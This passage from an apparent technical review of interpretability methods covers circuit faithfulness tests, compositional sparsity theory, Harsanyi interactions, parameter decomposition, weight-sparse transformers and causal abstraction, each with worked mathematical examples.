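They also prove that input-robustness and patching-robustness together make faithfulness monotonic, under two conditions. The patching region must include the input region. And if some components take certain values on one input and other components take certain values on another, a single input must be able to produce both sets of values.

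The second condition is very strong. It fails for the two-neuron network that computes $|x_1-x_2|$, because its neurons are never both positive at once, though each can be positive. It also fails for $a+p-p$. If we remove both $p$ and $-p$ by giving them their values on another input, they still cancel, so $\{a\}$ is faithful. If we remove only one of them, their values come from different inputs and no longer cancel. The greedy search therefore gets stuck at $\{a,p,-p\}$ as before, even with a perfect verifier.

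We could make faithfulness monotonic here by taking the value of each removed component from a different input. But then removing $p$ and $-p$ together also changes the output, and $\{a,p,-p\}$ becomes the smallest faithful circuit. So whether the cancelling pair belongs to the circuit depends on how we replace removed components as well as on the network.

To find the smallest circuits, Hadad and colleagues look for groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each group, and the smallest set that does so is a cardinally minimal circuit. In the network $\max(a,b+c)$, removing $a$ and $b$ breaks it, and so does removing $a$ and $c$. The smallest set that contains a component from each group is $\{a\}$.

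Listing only the small groups of components whose removal breaks the network gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In tests on 50 MNIST images, no circuit was smaller than its bound, and some matched it. If monotonicity holds, the circuits that matched are the smallest possible. Without monotonicity, the bound can be wrong. For $a+p-p$ with zero ablation, removing any one component breaks the network, so the bound is three components, even though $a$ alone is enough.

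### Testing circuits statistically

For language models, where proofs are infeasible, Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests for three properties expected of circuits. A circuit should perform as well as the model (preservation), the model should be unable to do the task without the circuit (localisation), and the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges (minimality).

The null hypothesis for preservation is that the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. If $s$ is the score on the task, this means

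$$\Big|P\big(s(C(x))>s(G(x))\big)-\tfrac12\Big|<0.1.$$

For localisation, the null hypothesis is that the score of the model without the circuit is statistically independent of the score of the full model. A permutation test shuffles one set of scores and checks whether the two sets are more closely related in their original pairing than after shuffling.

To test minimality, Shi and colleagues needed to know how much removing an irrelevant edge changes the score. They added random paths to the circuit, assumed these were irrelevant, and removed one of the added edges each time. The null hypothesis for each edge of the original circuit is that removing it changes the score more than removing an added edge does, in more than 90% of comparisons. Rejecting this for any edge means that the circuit has an unnecessary edge.

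They tested six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a program that compiles code into a transformer, so the correct circuit was known. Two more are in small transformers with only attention layers. Of these, the induction circuit continues repeated text, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The last two, IOI and greater-than, are in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

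| Circuit | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The docstring result is unclear. The paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that the circuit failed the minimality test and that fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from the added ones.

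A circuit passes each of the three tests if the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, so a test with too little data would pass almost any circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the first two tests miss a real difference. In the localisation test, the measured dependence rounds to 0.001 both for the induction circuit, which passed, and for the IOI circuit, which failed. The different results may therefore be partly due to the amount of data, since the induction task had only 40 text sequences.

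The preservation test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that is always slightly worse than the model fails, while one that is much better on half of the inputs and much worse on the other half passes. An exact copy of the model violates the null hypothesis as written, because it never outperforms the model. Shi and colleagues therefore didn't run this test on the Tracr circuits, which match their models by design. The other four circuits still clearly failed, as the IOI circuit outperformed the model on 24% of inputs and the other three on 10% or less.

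A circuit can fail the localisation test without being wrong. In the network $\max(a,b+c)$, the smallest circuit is $\{a\}$, but removing it has no effect because $b$ and $c$ still produce the same output. When a network has a backup mechanism, no circuit can satisfy both localisation and minimality, since a circuit that contains both mechanisms has components it doesn't need.

Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with random ones, under the null hypothesis that it matters no more than they do. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. The published circuits are therefore far from arbitrary,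 though some are larger than necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and 20% of those in IOI with little effect on faithfulness.

The results here also depended on the replacement rule. For IOI and greater-than, resampling the entire model did less damage than resampling only the circuit, but this didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

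### Many circuits for one behaviour

A network can have several circuits that pass every test of faithfulness and minimality. In the XOR example, $v_1$ alone computes the output, and so does either copy of $x_1$ combined with either copy of $x_1\oplus x_2$. This six-component network therefore has five subset-minimal circuits. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this kind of ambiguity perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

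Using toy models small enough to list all the candidate explanations, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that trained networks can also have more than one explanation that meets the field's criteria. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, structurally different circuits could meet these criteria at the same time in that study, as could different interpretations of what a circuit computes.

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D ... A B C". The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a control condition with tokens from the whole range. They searched for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one at a time if doing so has little effect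 on the output. Three runs for each model and condition produced 75 circuits.

The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger, but other evidence suggests that the models copy rare and common words in the same way. Edges found only in one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands, an intervention that the theory of causal abstraction formalises, also showed that the representations were interchangeable. Repeated searches within a single band gave different circuits as well, so the choice of edges was partly noise.

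Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their methods could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or answering from memory. In six of these models, they confirmed by direct ablation that the two rules relied on different components, and their methods detected the difference in all six. The methods could still have missed very small differences in the language models, or differences between token positions or between features within a component.

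These findings extend those of Méloux and colleagues to larger models, where the search again found many different subgraphs for one behaviour. They also provide evidence that the differences between these subgraphs may not matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that a search finds one example from a class of interchangeable circuits. If so, we should only make claims about what all the circuits in the class have in common.

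Members of such a class can work equally well on all inputs without sharing a mechanism. In the XOR network, $\{v_1\}$ copies $x_2$, while $\{v_2,v_4\}$ recovers it by combining two other values. Both are right on every input, so both would pass any test of whether they transfer to new conditions, but they have no components in common. The shared edges in the Pythia models are better evidence for a single mechanism, because two unrelated circuits wouldn't share a set of edges that accounts for nearly all of their performance.

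This evidence still has a gap, because all 75 circuits came from the same search method. The result of a greedy search depends on the order in which it tries to remove components. In the network $\max(a,b+c)$, a search that tries $a$ first always ends with $\{b,c\}$, whatever inputs we use, while one that tries $b$ and then $c$ always ends with $\{a\}$. Runs with the same order could therefore agree only because the search never reaches the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem by listing every candidate, which isn't possible for a language model. A practical substitute would be to vary the order, or to disable the edges the circuits share and search again. If the search found a second faithful circuit without those edges, the model would have more than one mechanism for copying.

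## Locality and sparsity in functions and weights

A circuit is simple if it has few components. A computation can also be simple because each of its steps uses only a few variables, however many steps there are. Some theorists think this second kind of simplicity explains why deep networks work. Whether trained networks compute this way internally is a separate question, which some researchers have tried to answer by looking for simple parts in the weights.

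### Functions built from small steps

Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, call a function of $d$ variables compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many functions, each of which depends on at most $c$ variables, where $c$ doesn't grow with $d$. For example,

$$f=g_7\big(g_5(g_1(x_1,x_2),g_2(x_3,x_4)),\;g_6(g_3(x_5,x_6),g_4(x_7,x_8))\big)$$

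has eight inputs and seven steps, and each step takes two inputs. The definition applies to a family of functions, one for every $d$, such as "does this image contain a car?" for images of every size. It excludes nothing if we apply it to a single function, because we can then set $c=d$.

Poggio (2025), in *Sparse Compositionality*, a set of lecture slides, points out that compositionality without sparsity is trivially true, since $f=I\circ f$, where $I$ returns its input unchanged. Limiting the number of variables per step isn't always enough either. Dahmen (2022), in *Compositional Sparsity, Approximation Classes, and Parametric Transport Equations*, cites a classical theorem that builds every continuous function on $[0,1]^d$ from functions of one variable and addition. In Kolmogorov's version,

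$$f(x)=\sum_{q=0}^{2d}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^d\varphi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big).$$

If we add two numbers at a time, this takes $4d^2+4d$ steps, or 288 for eight variables. This count is polynomial in $d$, so every continuous function meets the definition as written. But the one-variable functions can be so jagged that a network would need an enormous number of weights to approximate them. The definition therefore also needs a condition on how smooth the steps are, and the theorems about networks do assume one.

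Almost all functions of many bits are not compositionally sparse, because the limit on the number of steps rules them out. For example, there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ yes-or-no functions of 20 bits, but 400 two-input steps can compute fewer than $2^{8{,}600}$ of them, since each step has 16 possible functions and each of its inputs has at most 420 possible sources.

The number of layers must also be allowed to grow with $d$. *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) describes the graph of steps as having a fixed depth. Taken literally, this would exclude even the AND of all $d$ inputs, because ten layers of two-input steps, for example, can reach at most 1,024 inputs.

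Theorists care about this property because it avoids the *curse of dimensionality*, the exponential growth in the number of parameters with the number of inputs. To approximate a smooth function built from two-input steps to within $\varepsilon$, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ parameters, where $d$ is the number of inputs. A deep network with the same graph as the function needs only about $d\,\varepsilon^{-2}$. For eight inputs, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and constants set to 1, these estimates are 100 million parameters for the network with one hidden layer and 800 for the deep network.

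### Every feasible function has the property

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. For functions of bits, the proof goes as follows:

1. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, evaluates the function in $T$ steps, where $T$ is polynomial in $d$.
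2. Each step depends only on the machine's internal state and the symbol it is reading, so we can lay out the whole run as a circuit of logical gates. A standard construction needs on the order of $T\log T$ gates.
3. We replace every gate that has $k>2$ inputs with a tree of $k-1$ two-input gates. An AND of 12 inputs, for instance, becomes 11 ANDs of two inputs.
4. The result is a graph without cycles that has polynomially many steps, each with two inputs.

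If a program takes $d^2$ steps on 1,000 bits, the circuit has about 20 million gates, again with constants set to 1.

*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists GPT-5 as a co-author, handles real-valued functions by first rounding every input to $n$ bits and the output to $m$ bits. The same argument then gives a circuit whose size is polynomial in $n+m$. Replacing each gate with a small group of neurons turns the circuit into a network accurate to within $2^{-m}$. The variables in this network are single bits and pieces of a machine's memory, so there is no reason to expect them to mean anything to a person.

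Poggio and Fraser also claim the converse, that for computable functions, compositional sparsity is equivalent to being computable in polynomial time. This isn't quite right. Suppose $f_d$ ignores its input and outputs 1 if the $d$th computer program eventually halts, and 0 otherwise. Each $f_d$ is a constant, which is as sparse as a function can be, but no program can compute the whole family. Restricting the claim to computable functions rules out this example, but the same construction works with a solvable problem that takes more than polynomial time. To make the equivalence true for functions of bits, we also have to require a single efficient program that writes out the graph for every $d$. Poggio mentions this requirement in a later paper but treats it as inessential.

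### Gravity and other objections

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, doubt that real-world functions are generally compositionally sparse. Their counterexample is a mass moving under gravity. Its path depends on every other mass in the universe, so they conclude that the path can't depend on a "few constituent functions" that each take a small subset of the inputs.

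They take this wording from Poggio and Fraser's informal description. The formal definition allows polynomially many functions, and it limits only how many variables each step uses, not how many the whole function uses. In Newton's theory, the acceleration of body $i$ is

$$a_i=\sum_{j\ne i}Gm_j\frac{r_j-r_i}{\|r_j-r_i\|^3}.$$

Each term depends on seven numbers: the mass $m_j$ and the three coordinates of each of the two bodies. We can add the terms two at a time. With 1,000 bodies, each acceleration takes 999 terms and 998 vector additions. A simulation repeats this for every body at every time step, so the total work grows with the square of the number of bodies rather than exponentially.

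In Einstein's theory, we can't split the force into pairs this way, but influences travel no faster than light. Poggio's slides include a theorem for this kind of system. If the state at each place depends only on nearby places a moment earlier, the state of a region after $T$ moments has a graph with $T$ layers and a bounded number of inputs per step.

Poggio suggests chaotic systems as an exception, because small errors in them grow exponentially. But if an error doubles every second, each extra second of the forecast requires only one more binary digit of accuracy at the start. The amount of computation then grows polynomially with the length of the forecast, although it grows exponentially with the number of digits needed to write that length down. So we can't tell whether a system is an exception just from knowing that it is chaotic.

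Dominitz and Manski also argue more generally that it isn't surprising that a network approximates a function well if the two have the same structure. They quote a 2020 comment by Shamir that such results replace a curse of dimensionality with a "curse of sparsity", because they hold only if the unknown function has the assumed structure. The theorem about efficient computation partly answers this, since it shows that the class of such functions is very large. But the network's graph still has to match the function's graph, which we don't know in practice.

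### What this implies about a trained network

A trained network is an efficient program, so the function it computes is compositionally sparse. For example, a neuron with 4,096 inputs performs 4,096 multiplications by fixed weights, 4,096 additions (including the bias) and one ReLU, and each step takes at most two variables. The same is true of a network with random weights. If all feasible functions have a property, we can't learn how training organised a network by finding that property in it.

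The theorem also does not determine which steps a network uses. Poggio calls the decomposition "very non-unique", and Danhofer and colleagues list how networks arrive at one decomposition rather than another as an open problem. The four algorithms for the XOR network in an earlier section are a small example of this non-uniqueness.

Training may also fail to find any such decomposition. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich and colleagues that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, some functions with polynomial-size circuits can't be learned efficiently from examples of inputs and outputs. Learning the same function from examples of each intermediate step can be much easier, because a step with two binary inputs has only four cases. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that this is why writing out their reasoning helps language models.

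They also cite a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated features for Texas and then used them to produce "Austin". This is better evidence than the theorem because the result could have been different, since the model might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. But it doesn't show how many variables each step used.

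*A Perspective* concedes that a network's sparse structure may not be explicit in its weights, but it makes a prediction about transformer MLP blocks that it calls falsifiable. After a suitable reordering of the coordinates, the weight matrices should be close to matrices with at most about $k$ non-zero entries in each row or column, where $k$ is the number of variables per step and doesn't depend on the network's width. Pruning the other weights (setting them to zero) should then cause little loss of accuracy.

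This prediction doesn't follow from the theorem. The neuron in the earlier example that adds a thousand numbers computes a compositionally sparse function, but it needs all thousand of its weights. Reordering also can't undo a rotation. If a neuron reads only the first of two coordinates, its weights are $(1,0)$. After we rotate the residual stream by 45 degrees, they become about $(0.71,0.71)$, and the network computes exactly the same function with twice as many non-zero weights.

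We can still test the prediction that $k$ is constant by comparing models of different widths. *A Perspective* mentions reports that researchers have pruned up to 99% of the weights in some language models without much harm, but a percentage at a single size isn't enough. At a width of 4,096, pruning 99% leaves about 41 weights per row. If $k$ is constant, a similar model with a width of 16,384 should also need about 41, which means pruning 99.75%. If it needs 164, the number of weights grows with the width and the prediction is wrong.

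### Harsanyi interactions

Another notion of sparsity concerns the joint effects of inputs. Suppose we keep the input variables in a set $T$ and replace the others with a baseline value, for example by masking words in a sentence. Let $v(T)$ be the network's output. The Harsanyi interaction, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is the part of the output that is due to the variables in $S$ jointly:

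$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

If the output is 0 when two words are both masked, 1 when only the first is present, 2 when only the second is present, and 7 when both are present, then the interaction of the pair is $7-1-2+0=4$. The words contribute 1 and 2 individually, and the pair contributes another 4.

The interactions of all subsets of $T$ sum to exactly $v(T)$. This is true of every function, even a table of random numbers, because the formula only rewrites $2^n$ outputs as $2^n$ interactions. The claim that most of these interactions are close to zero, however, is empirical.

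In 2023, Ren, Zhang and colleagues proved that only a small number of interactions can be large if a network satisfies three conditions:

- Derivatives of the output above some order $M$ are zero, which rules out interactions among more than $M$ variables.
- On average, the output rises as we unmask more variables.
- The output doesn't fall too quickly as we mask variables. If $\bar u(m)$ is the average output with $m$ variables left, measured from the fully masked output, then $\bar u(m')\ge(m'/m)^p\,\bar u(m)$ for all $m'\le m$ and some fixed power $p$.

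The number of interactions above a given threshold then grows only polynomially with the number of variables. With 20 variables and $M=3$, the first condition alone reduces the number of sets that could interact from more than a million to 1,350.

For a ReLU network, that condition requires more than zero second derivatives within each linear region, because interactions can also come from the boundaries between regions. In the XOR network, all second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, because the network is linear within each region. But its output is 0 with both inputs masked, 1 with only one input present and 0 with both present, so the interaction of the pair is $0-1-1+0=-2$.

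A bound on the number of large interactions doesn't make the small ones negligible, because a million interactions of 0.001 could add up to 1,000. So we have to check separately that the large ones alone reproduce the output, as Ren and colleagues did on randomly masked inputs.

Even if a few interactions reproduce the output, they describe the network's behaviour and not how it works. For example, the network that computes $|x_1-x_2|$ and the XOR network with the count and AND neurons have the same interactions on binary inputs, although their hidden neurons detect different properties. Each list of interactions also applies to only one input, so a different sentence can have a different list.

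### Parity, sparse and dense at once

Parity shows that compositional sparsity and sparse interactions are different properties. The parity of $d$ bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. We can compute it with $d-1$ two-input XOR steps, so it is compositionally sparse.

Now take an input of all ones and mask bits by setting them to 0. The output $v(T)$ is 1 if $T$ has an odd number of elements and 0 if it has an even number. For sets of one, two and three bits, the interactions are

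$$1-0=1,\qquad 0-2\cdot1+0=-2,\qquad 1-3\cdot0+3\cdot1-0=4,$$

and in general $I(S)=(-2)^{|S|-1}$ for every non-empty set. With ten bits, nine small steps produce 1,023 non-zero interactions, the largest of which has size 512.

This doesn't contradict Ren and colleagues' theorem, because parity violates all three conditions. It has interactions of every order, and as we unmask bits, the output alternates between 0 and 1 instead of rising.

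If a function depends only on which variables are present and has only polynomially many non-zero interactions, we can compute it in polynomially many small steps by multiplying the variables in each interacting set two at a time and adding up the results. However, a function that can be computed in few small steps may still have many interactions.

Parity also shows how much depends on the baseline. We can write it as

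$$\frac12\Big(1-\prod_{i=1}^d(1-2x_i)\Big).$$

If we mask a bit by setting it to $\tfrac12$ instead of 0, its factor in the product becomes zero. The output is then $\tfrac12$ unless every bit is present, so the only non-zero interaction is the one among all $d$ bits (apart from the constant for the empty set). Changing the baseline from 0 to $\tfrac12$ therefore reduces the number of interactions in the same formula from 1,023 to one. Anyone who claims that a network has sparse interactions has to state the baseline and a rule for choosing it that doesn't depend on the result.

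### Components that add up to the weights

Neither of these notions refers to the network's weights. Parameter decomposition does, because it treats a mechanism as a part of the weights. In 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes the list $\theta$ of all the network's weights as a sum of components $P_c$, each the same size as $\theta$. The components should add up to the weights, only a few should be necessary for any one input, and each should be simple. In outline, the method minimises

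$$\Big\|\theta-\sum_cP_c\Big\|^2+\beta_1D\Big(f_\theta(x),f_{\sum_{c\in K(x)}P_c}(x)\Big)+\beta_2\sum_{c\in K(x)}\sum_{l,m}|\sigma_{c,l,m}|^p.$$

Here $K(x)$ is the set of $k$ components that seem to matter most for the input $x$, judged by the gradients of the output, and $D$ measures how much the output changes when the network uses only those components. The singular values of component $c$ in layer $l$ are $\sigma_{c,l,m}$. For small $p$, the last term approximates the rank of the matrices, so it favours components that read from and write to few directions.

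Each of the three terms rules out a trivial solution. Without the first, the components could be unrelated to the original weights. Without the second, every individual weight could be its own component, which is as simple as possible but leaves as many components as weights. Without the third, the whole network could be a single component, which equals the original weights and is the only component needed for any input.

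In the toy model of superposition with five features in two dimensions, the weight matrix $W$ has one column for each feature, and these columns are a natural choice of components. If only the third feature is active, with strength 1, and the bias is $-0.31$ as in the earlier example, the full network outputs 0.69 for that feature and 0 for the others. If we keep only the third column, the output for the third feature is still $1-0.31=0.69$. The others receive only their negative bias, which the ReLU turns into 0. One component is therefore enough for this input. Braun and colleagues' method recovered components like these, one for each feature.

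They also applied it to the network that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and found components that corresponded to individual functions. This looked like a success until Bhagat and colleagues traced the network's performance to an accident of its design. Checking a decomposition against what researchers expect isn't reliable if they misunderstood the network.

The method was expensive, because every component is as large as the network, and its results depended heavily on its settings. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey proposed stochastic parameter decomposition. It splits each weight matrix separately into subcomponents of rank one,

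$$W\approx\sum_cu_cv_c^\top,$$

and there can be more of these than the rank of $W$. A small auxiliary network estimates the importance $g_c(x)$ of each subcomponent for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1, and penalises any change in the output. Another penalty keeps the importances small. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 must therefore make no difference whether it is present, absent or partly present.

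This is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose two subcomponents contribute $p$ and $-p$ to the output, like the cancelling pair in the earlier circuit example. Removing both doesn't change the output, so a method that only tested this would classify both as unimportant. But scaling them by random numbers, such as 0.8 and 0.3, changes their total contribution from 0 to $0.5p$, so at least one of them has to count as important.

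Bushnaq and colleagues found that the new method recovered the known mechanisms in toy models more accurately and was less sensitive to its settings. But it finds subcomponents within single matrices, so researchers must then assemble any mechanism that spans several layers. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to transformers. It recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that continues repeated text, and found subcomponents in GPT-2 small related to concepts such as golf and basketball. Nobody knows the correct decomposition of a real language model, so recognisable subcomponents in one are weaker evidence than a recovered mechanism in a toy model.

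Two sets of weights that compute the same function could also have different best decompositions. The change of key and query coordinates that Yao and colleagues used to argue against cosines preserves the function and each component's rank, but it can change the singular values and the squared error. For example, the stretch $\text{diag}(1,10)$ turns a component with singular values 1 and 1 into one with singular values 1 and 10. A useful test would be to check whether the components stay the same after such a change.

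### Codes in the signs of the weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit look for mechanisms in the weights without training anything. They mostly ignore the sizes of the weights and record only whether each is positive, negative or zero. They propose that a network gives each feature a code, which is a set of neurons, and that those neurons receive all the inputs needed to compute the feature.

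Suppose a layer has to compute $x_3\wedge x_6$ ($x_3$ AND $x_6$), and the code for this feature is neurons 4 and 10. Then the weights from $x_3$ and $x_6$ to both neurons are 1, and each neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_3+x_6-1)$. Because the two inputs share this code, we can read from the weight matrix which inputs the network combines.

Codes can share neurons, which makes the neurons polysemantic. Suppose the code for $x_2\wedge x_4$ uses neurons 4 and 7. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1 and all other inputs are 0, neuron 4 receives two ones and wrongly outputs 1. But neurons 7 and 10 output 0, so neither code is fully active, and a later layer can compute that both ANDs are false. The construction by Hänni and colleagues uses the same principle, with each neuron taking part in many ANDs, but the question here is whether ordinary training finds it.

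Small networks trained by gradient descent apparently do learn such codes. Adler and colleagues report them in networks with one hidden layer that learned logical formulas, such as an OR of several ANDs, and in a network for a one-dimensional version of a vision task. In some of these networks, they extracted the whole computation from the weights. The learned thresholds weren't exactly 1, so the networks computed a softer version of the logic.

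Some shared signs would occur by chance. If half of all weights were positive at random, any two inputs would both have positive weights to about a quarter of the neurons, or 12 or 13 out of 50. Adler and colleagues therefore checked their patterns against random weights and found that the patterns occurred much more often than they would by chance. They also saw the codes form gradually during training.

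The theory predicts that a network should fail when it runs out of room for codes. Suppose each code has four of 50 neurons and any two codes share at most one neuron. There are 1,225 pairs of neurons, and each code uses six that no other code can use, so at most 204 codes fit. Adler and colleagues found that accuracy broke down as formulas became longer and the codes no longer fitted, and the networks didn't seem to have another method. This is a more demanding test than finding the codes, because it checks a prediction about when the network should make mistakes.

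It is unclear whether the approach works for larger networks. The signs of the weights are meaningful here because the inputs are individual logical variables, but in a residual stream, a rotation can change the signs without changing the function. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose writing each weight matrix as a product $W=CD$, where $D$ decodes the features from the previous layer and $C$ assigns them their new codes. But every matrix has such a factorisation, for example with $D$ as the identity, so the proposal is a claim about the network only if we restrict $C$ and $D$.

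### Training with few weights

Researchers can also train models to have sparse weights. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until about one in a thousand was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also limited how many activations could be non-zero, though much less severely.

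They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and other individual coordinates that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

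The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where the model uses it to predict the matching mark.

Part of the difference in circuit size follows from the method. Gao and colleagues measured a circuit by counting its connections, and each neuron in a sparse model has far fewer of them. Small circuits weren't guaranteed, though, because a sparse model could have spread each task over many neurons. Each part of the circuit for quotation marks also has a clear role, which having few connections wouldn't ensure.

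Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had not scaled past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. These results count somewhat against Poggio's prediction that networks need only a few weights per neuron, but they don't refute it, because the sparsity constraint applied to all the matrices, not just the MLP blocks, and the training method may not find the best sparse weights.

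Small circuits in a sparse model also don't show that an ordinary model uses the same circuits. Limiting the number of non-zero weights during training favors features aligned with individual coordinates, because rotating them would make the weights dense. Ordinary training doesn't create this pressure in a transformer's residual stream. An ordinary transformer could use the same mechanism in rotated coordinates, where the weights look dense, or it could use a different mechanism, and counting non-zero weights can't show which.

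Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with linear maps, which they call bridges, that translate between a sparse model's activations and those of an existing ordinary model. They could then change an interpretable activation in the sparse model and apply the translated change to the ordinary one. In early experiments, some of these changes had the expected effect. This is evidence that the ordinary model can respond to the same variables, but a direction can steer a model even if the model doesn't normally use it. A stronger test would be to remove the translated directions from the ordinary model and check whether it stops closing strings correctly but keeps its other abilities.

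## Matching a whole network to an explanation

Features, circuits and weight components describe parts of a network. To claim that the whole network carries out a particular algorithm, we also have to say how its states translate into the steps of that algorithm. We can then test the claim by comparing two results. We get the first by changing the network or letting it run, then translating the outcome. We get the second by translating first, then taking the corresponding step in the explanation. We can draw these as two paths along the sides of a square, with the network along the top, the explanation along the bottom and a translation down each side. If both paths always give the same result, the square *commutes* and the explanation is right.

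For example, shifting the binary number 101 one place to the left gives 1010. We normally read 101 as five and 1010 as ten, so "the shift doubles the number" is a correct explanation. But if we read the digits from the other end, with the ones on the left, both are five, and "the shift leaves the number unchanged" is also correct. An explanation in this sense always includes a translation, and the test may exclude very little if we can choose any translation.

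### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues developed one theory of this kind in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). They compare a neural network to the weather or an economy, where huge numbers of small variables interact. They want to describe the network with a few larger variables that still reflect its internal workings. The explanation takes the form of a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others. Any program can be written as a causal model (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024), so this requirement alone excludes no algorithm.

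Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, give the formal definitions. To intervene on an algorithm, we fix the value of a variable and compute everything after it as usual. An abstraction map $\tau$ translates the network's state into values for the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention $I$ on the network and its translation $I'$,

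$$\tau(\text{network state after }I)=\text{algorithm state after }I'.$$

In the strictest version, each variable has its own set of neurons. A looser version first applies an invertible function $\phi$, called the *alignment map*, to each layer's activation, then gives each variable its own set of the resulting coordinates. If $\phi$ is a rotation, for instance, a variable can correspond to a direction that no single neuron represents.

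The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the coordinates assigned to the variable.
2. Run it on another input, the base, and replace those coordinates with the recorded ones.
3. Convert the result back into an ordinary activation with $\phi^{-1}$ and let the later layers finish.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

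Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree. In distributed alignment search, researchers choose how many coordinates each variable gets, then train $\phi$ to make the outputs agree while keeping the network's weights fixed. They usually treat high accuracy on new swaps as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three positive numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Its hidden layer is $h=(x+y,\;z,\;y)$ and its output is $h_1+h_2$, so the third neuron, $h_3=y$, has no effect on the output. The proposed algorithm first computes $s=x+y$ and then $s+z$.

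Let the base be $(1,2,3)$ and the source $(4,5,2)$. Their hidden activations are $(3,3,2)$ and $(9,2,5)$. If we copy the first neuron from the source into the base, the activation becomes $(9,3,2)$ and the network outputs 12. The algorithm also gives 12 when we take $s=9$ from the source and $z=3$ from the base. The network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs, so the interchange accuracy is 100%.

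An alternative algorithm first computes $t=y+z$ and then $x+t$. With $t=7$ from the source and $x=1$ from the base, it predicts an output of 8. But swapping whole neurons can only give 5, 6, 11 or 12, so this algorithm does not match the network if each variable must have its own neurons.

The rival passes if we allow any invertible linear map. Let

$$\phi(h)=(h_2+h_3,\;h_1-h_3,\;h_3),$$

which turns the hidden activation into $(t,x,y)$. The base becomes $(5,1,2)$, and replacing its first coordinate with the source's gives $(7,1,2)$. Converting back gives $h=(3,5,2)$, with an output of 8 as predicted. This swap works for every pair of inputs, because it reads $y$ from the neuron that the network ignores and writes the result to the neuron for $z$, which the network uses.

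According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues similarly warned in 2024 that swapping a subspace can change a model's behaviour through a parallel pathway instead of the intended variable. Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that they depend on how one defines causality.

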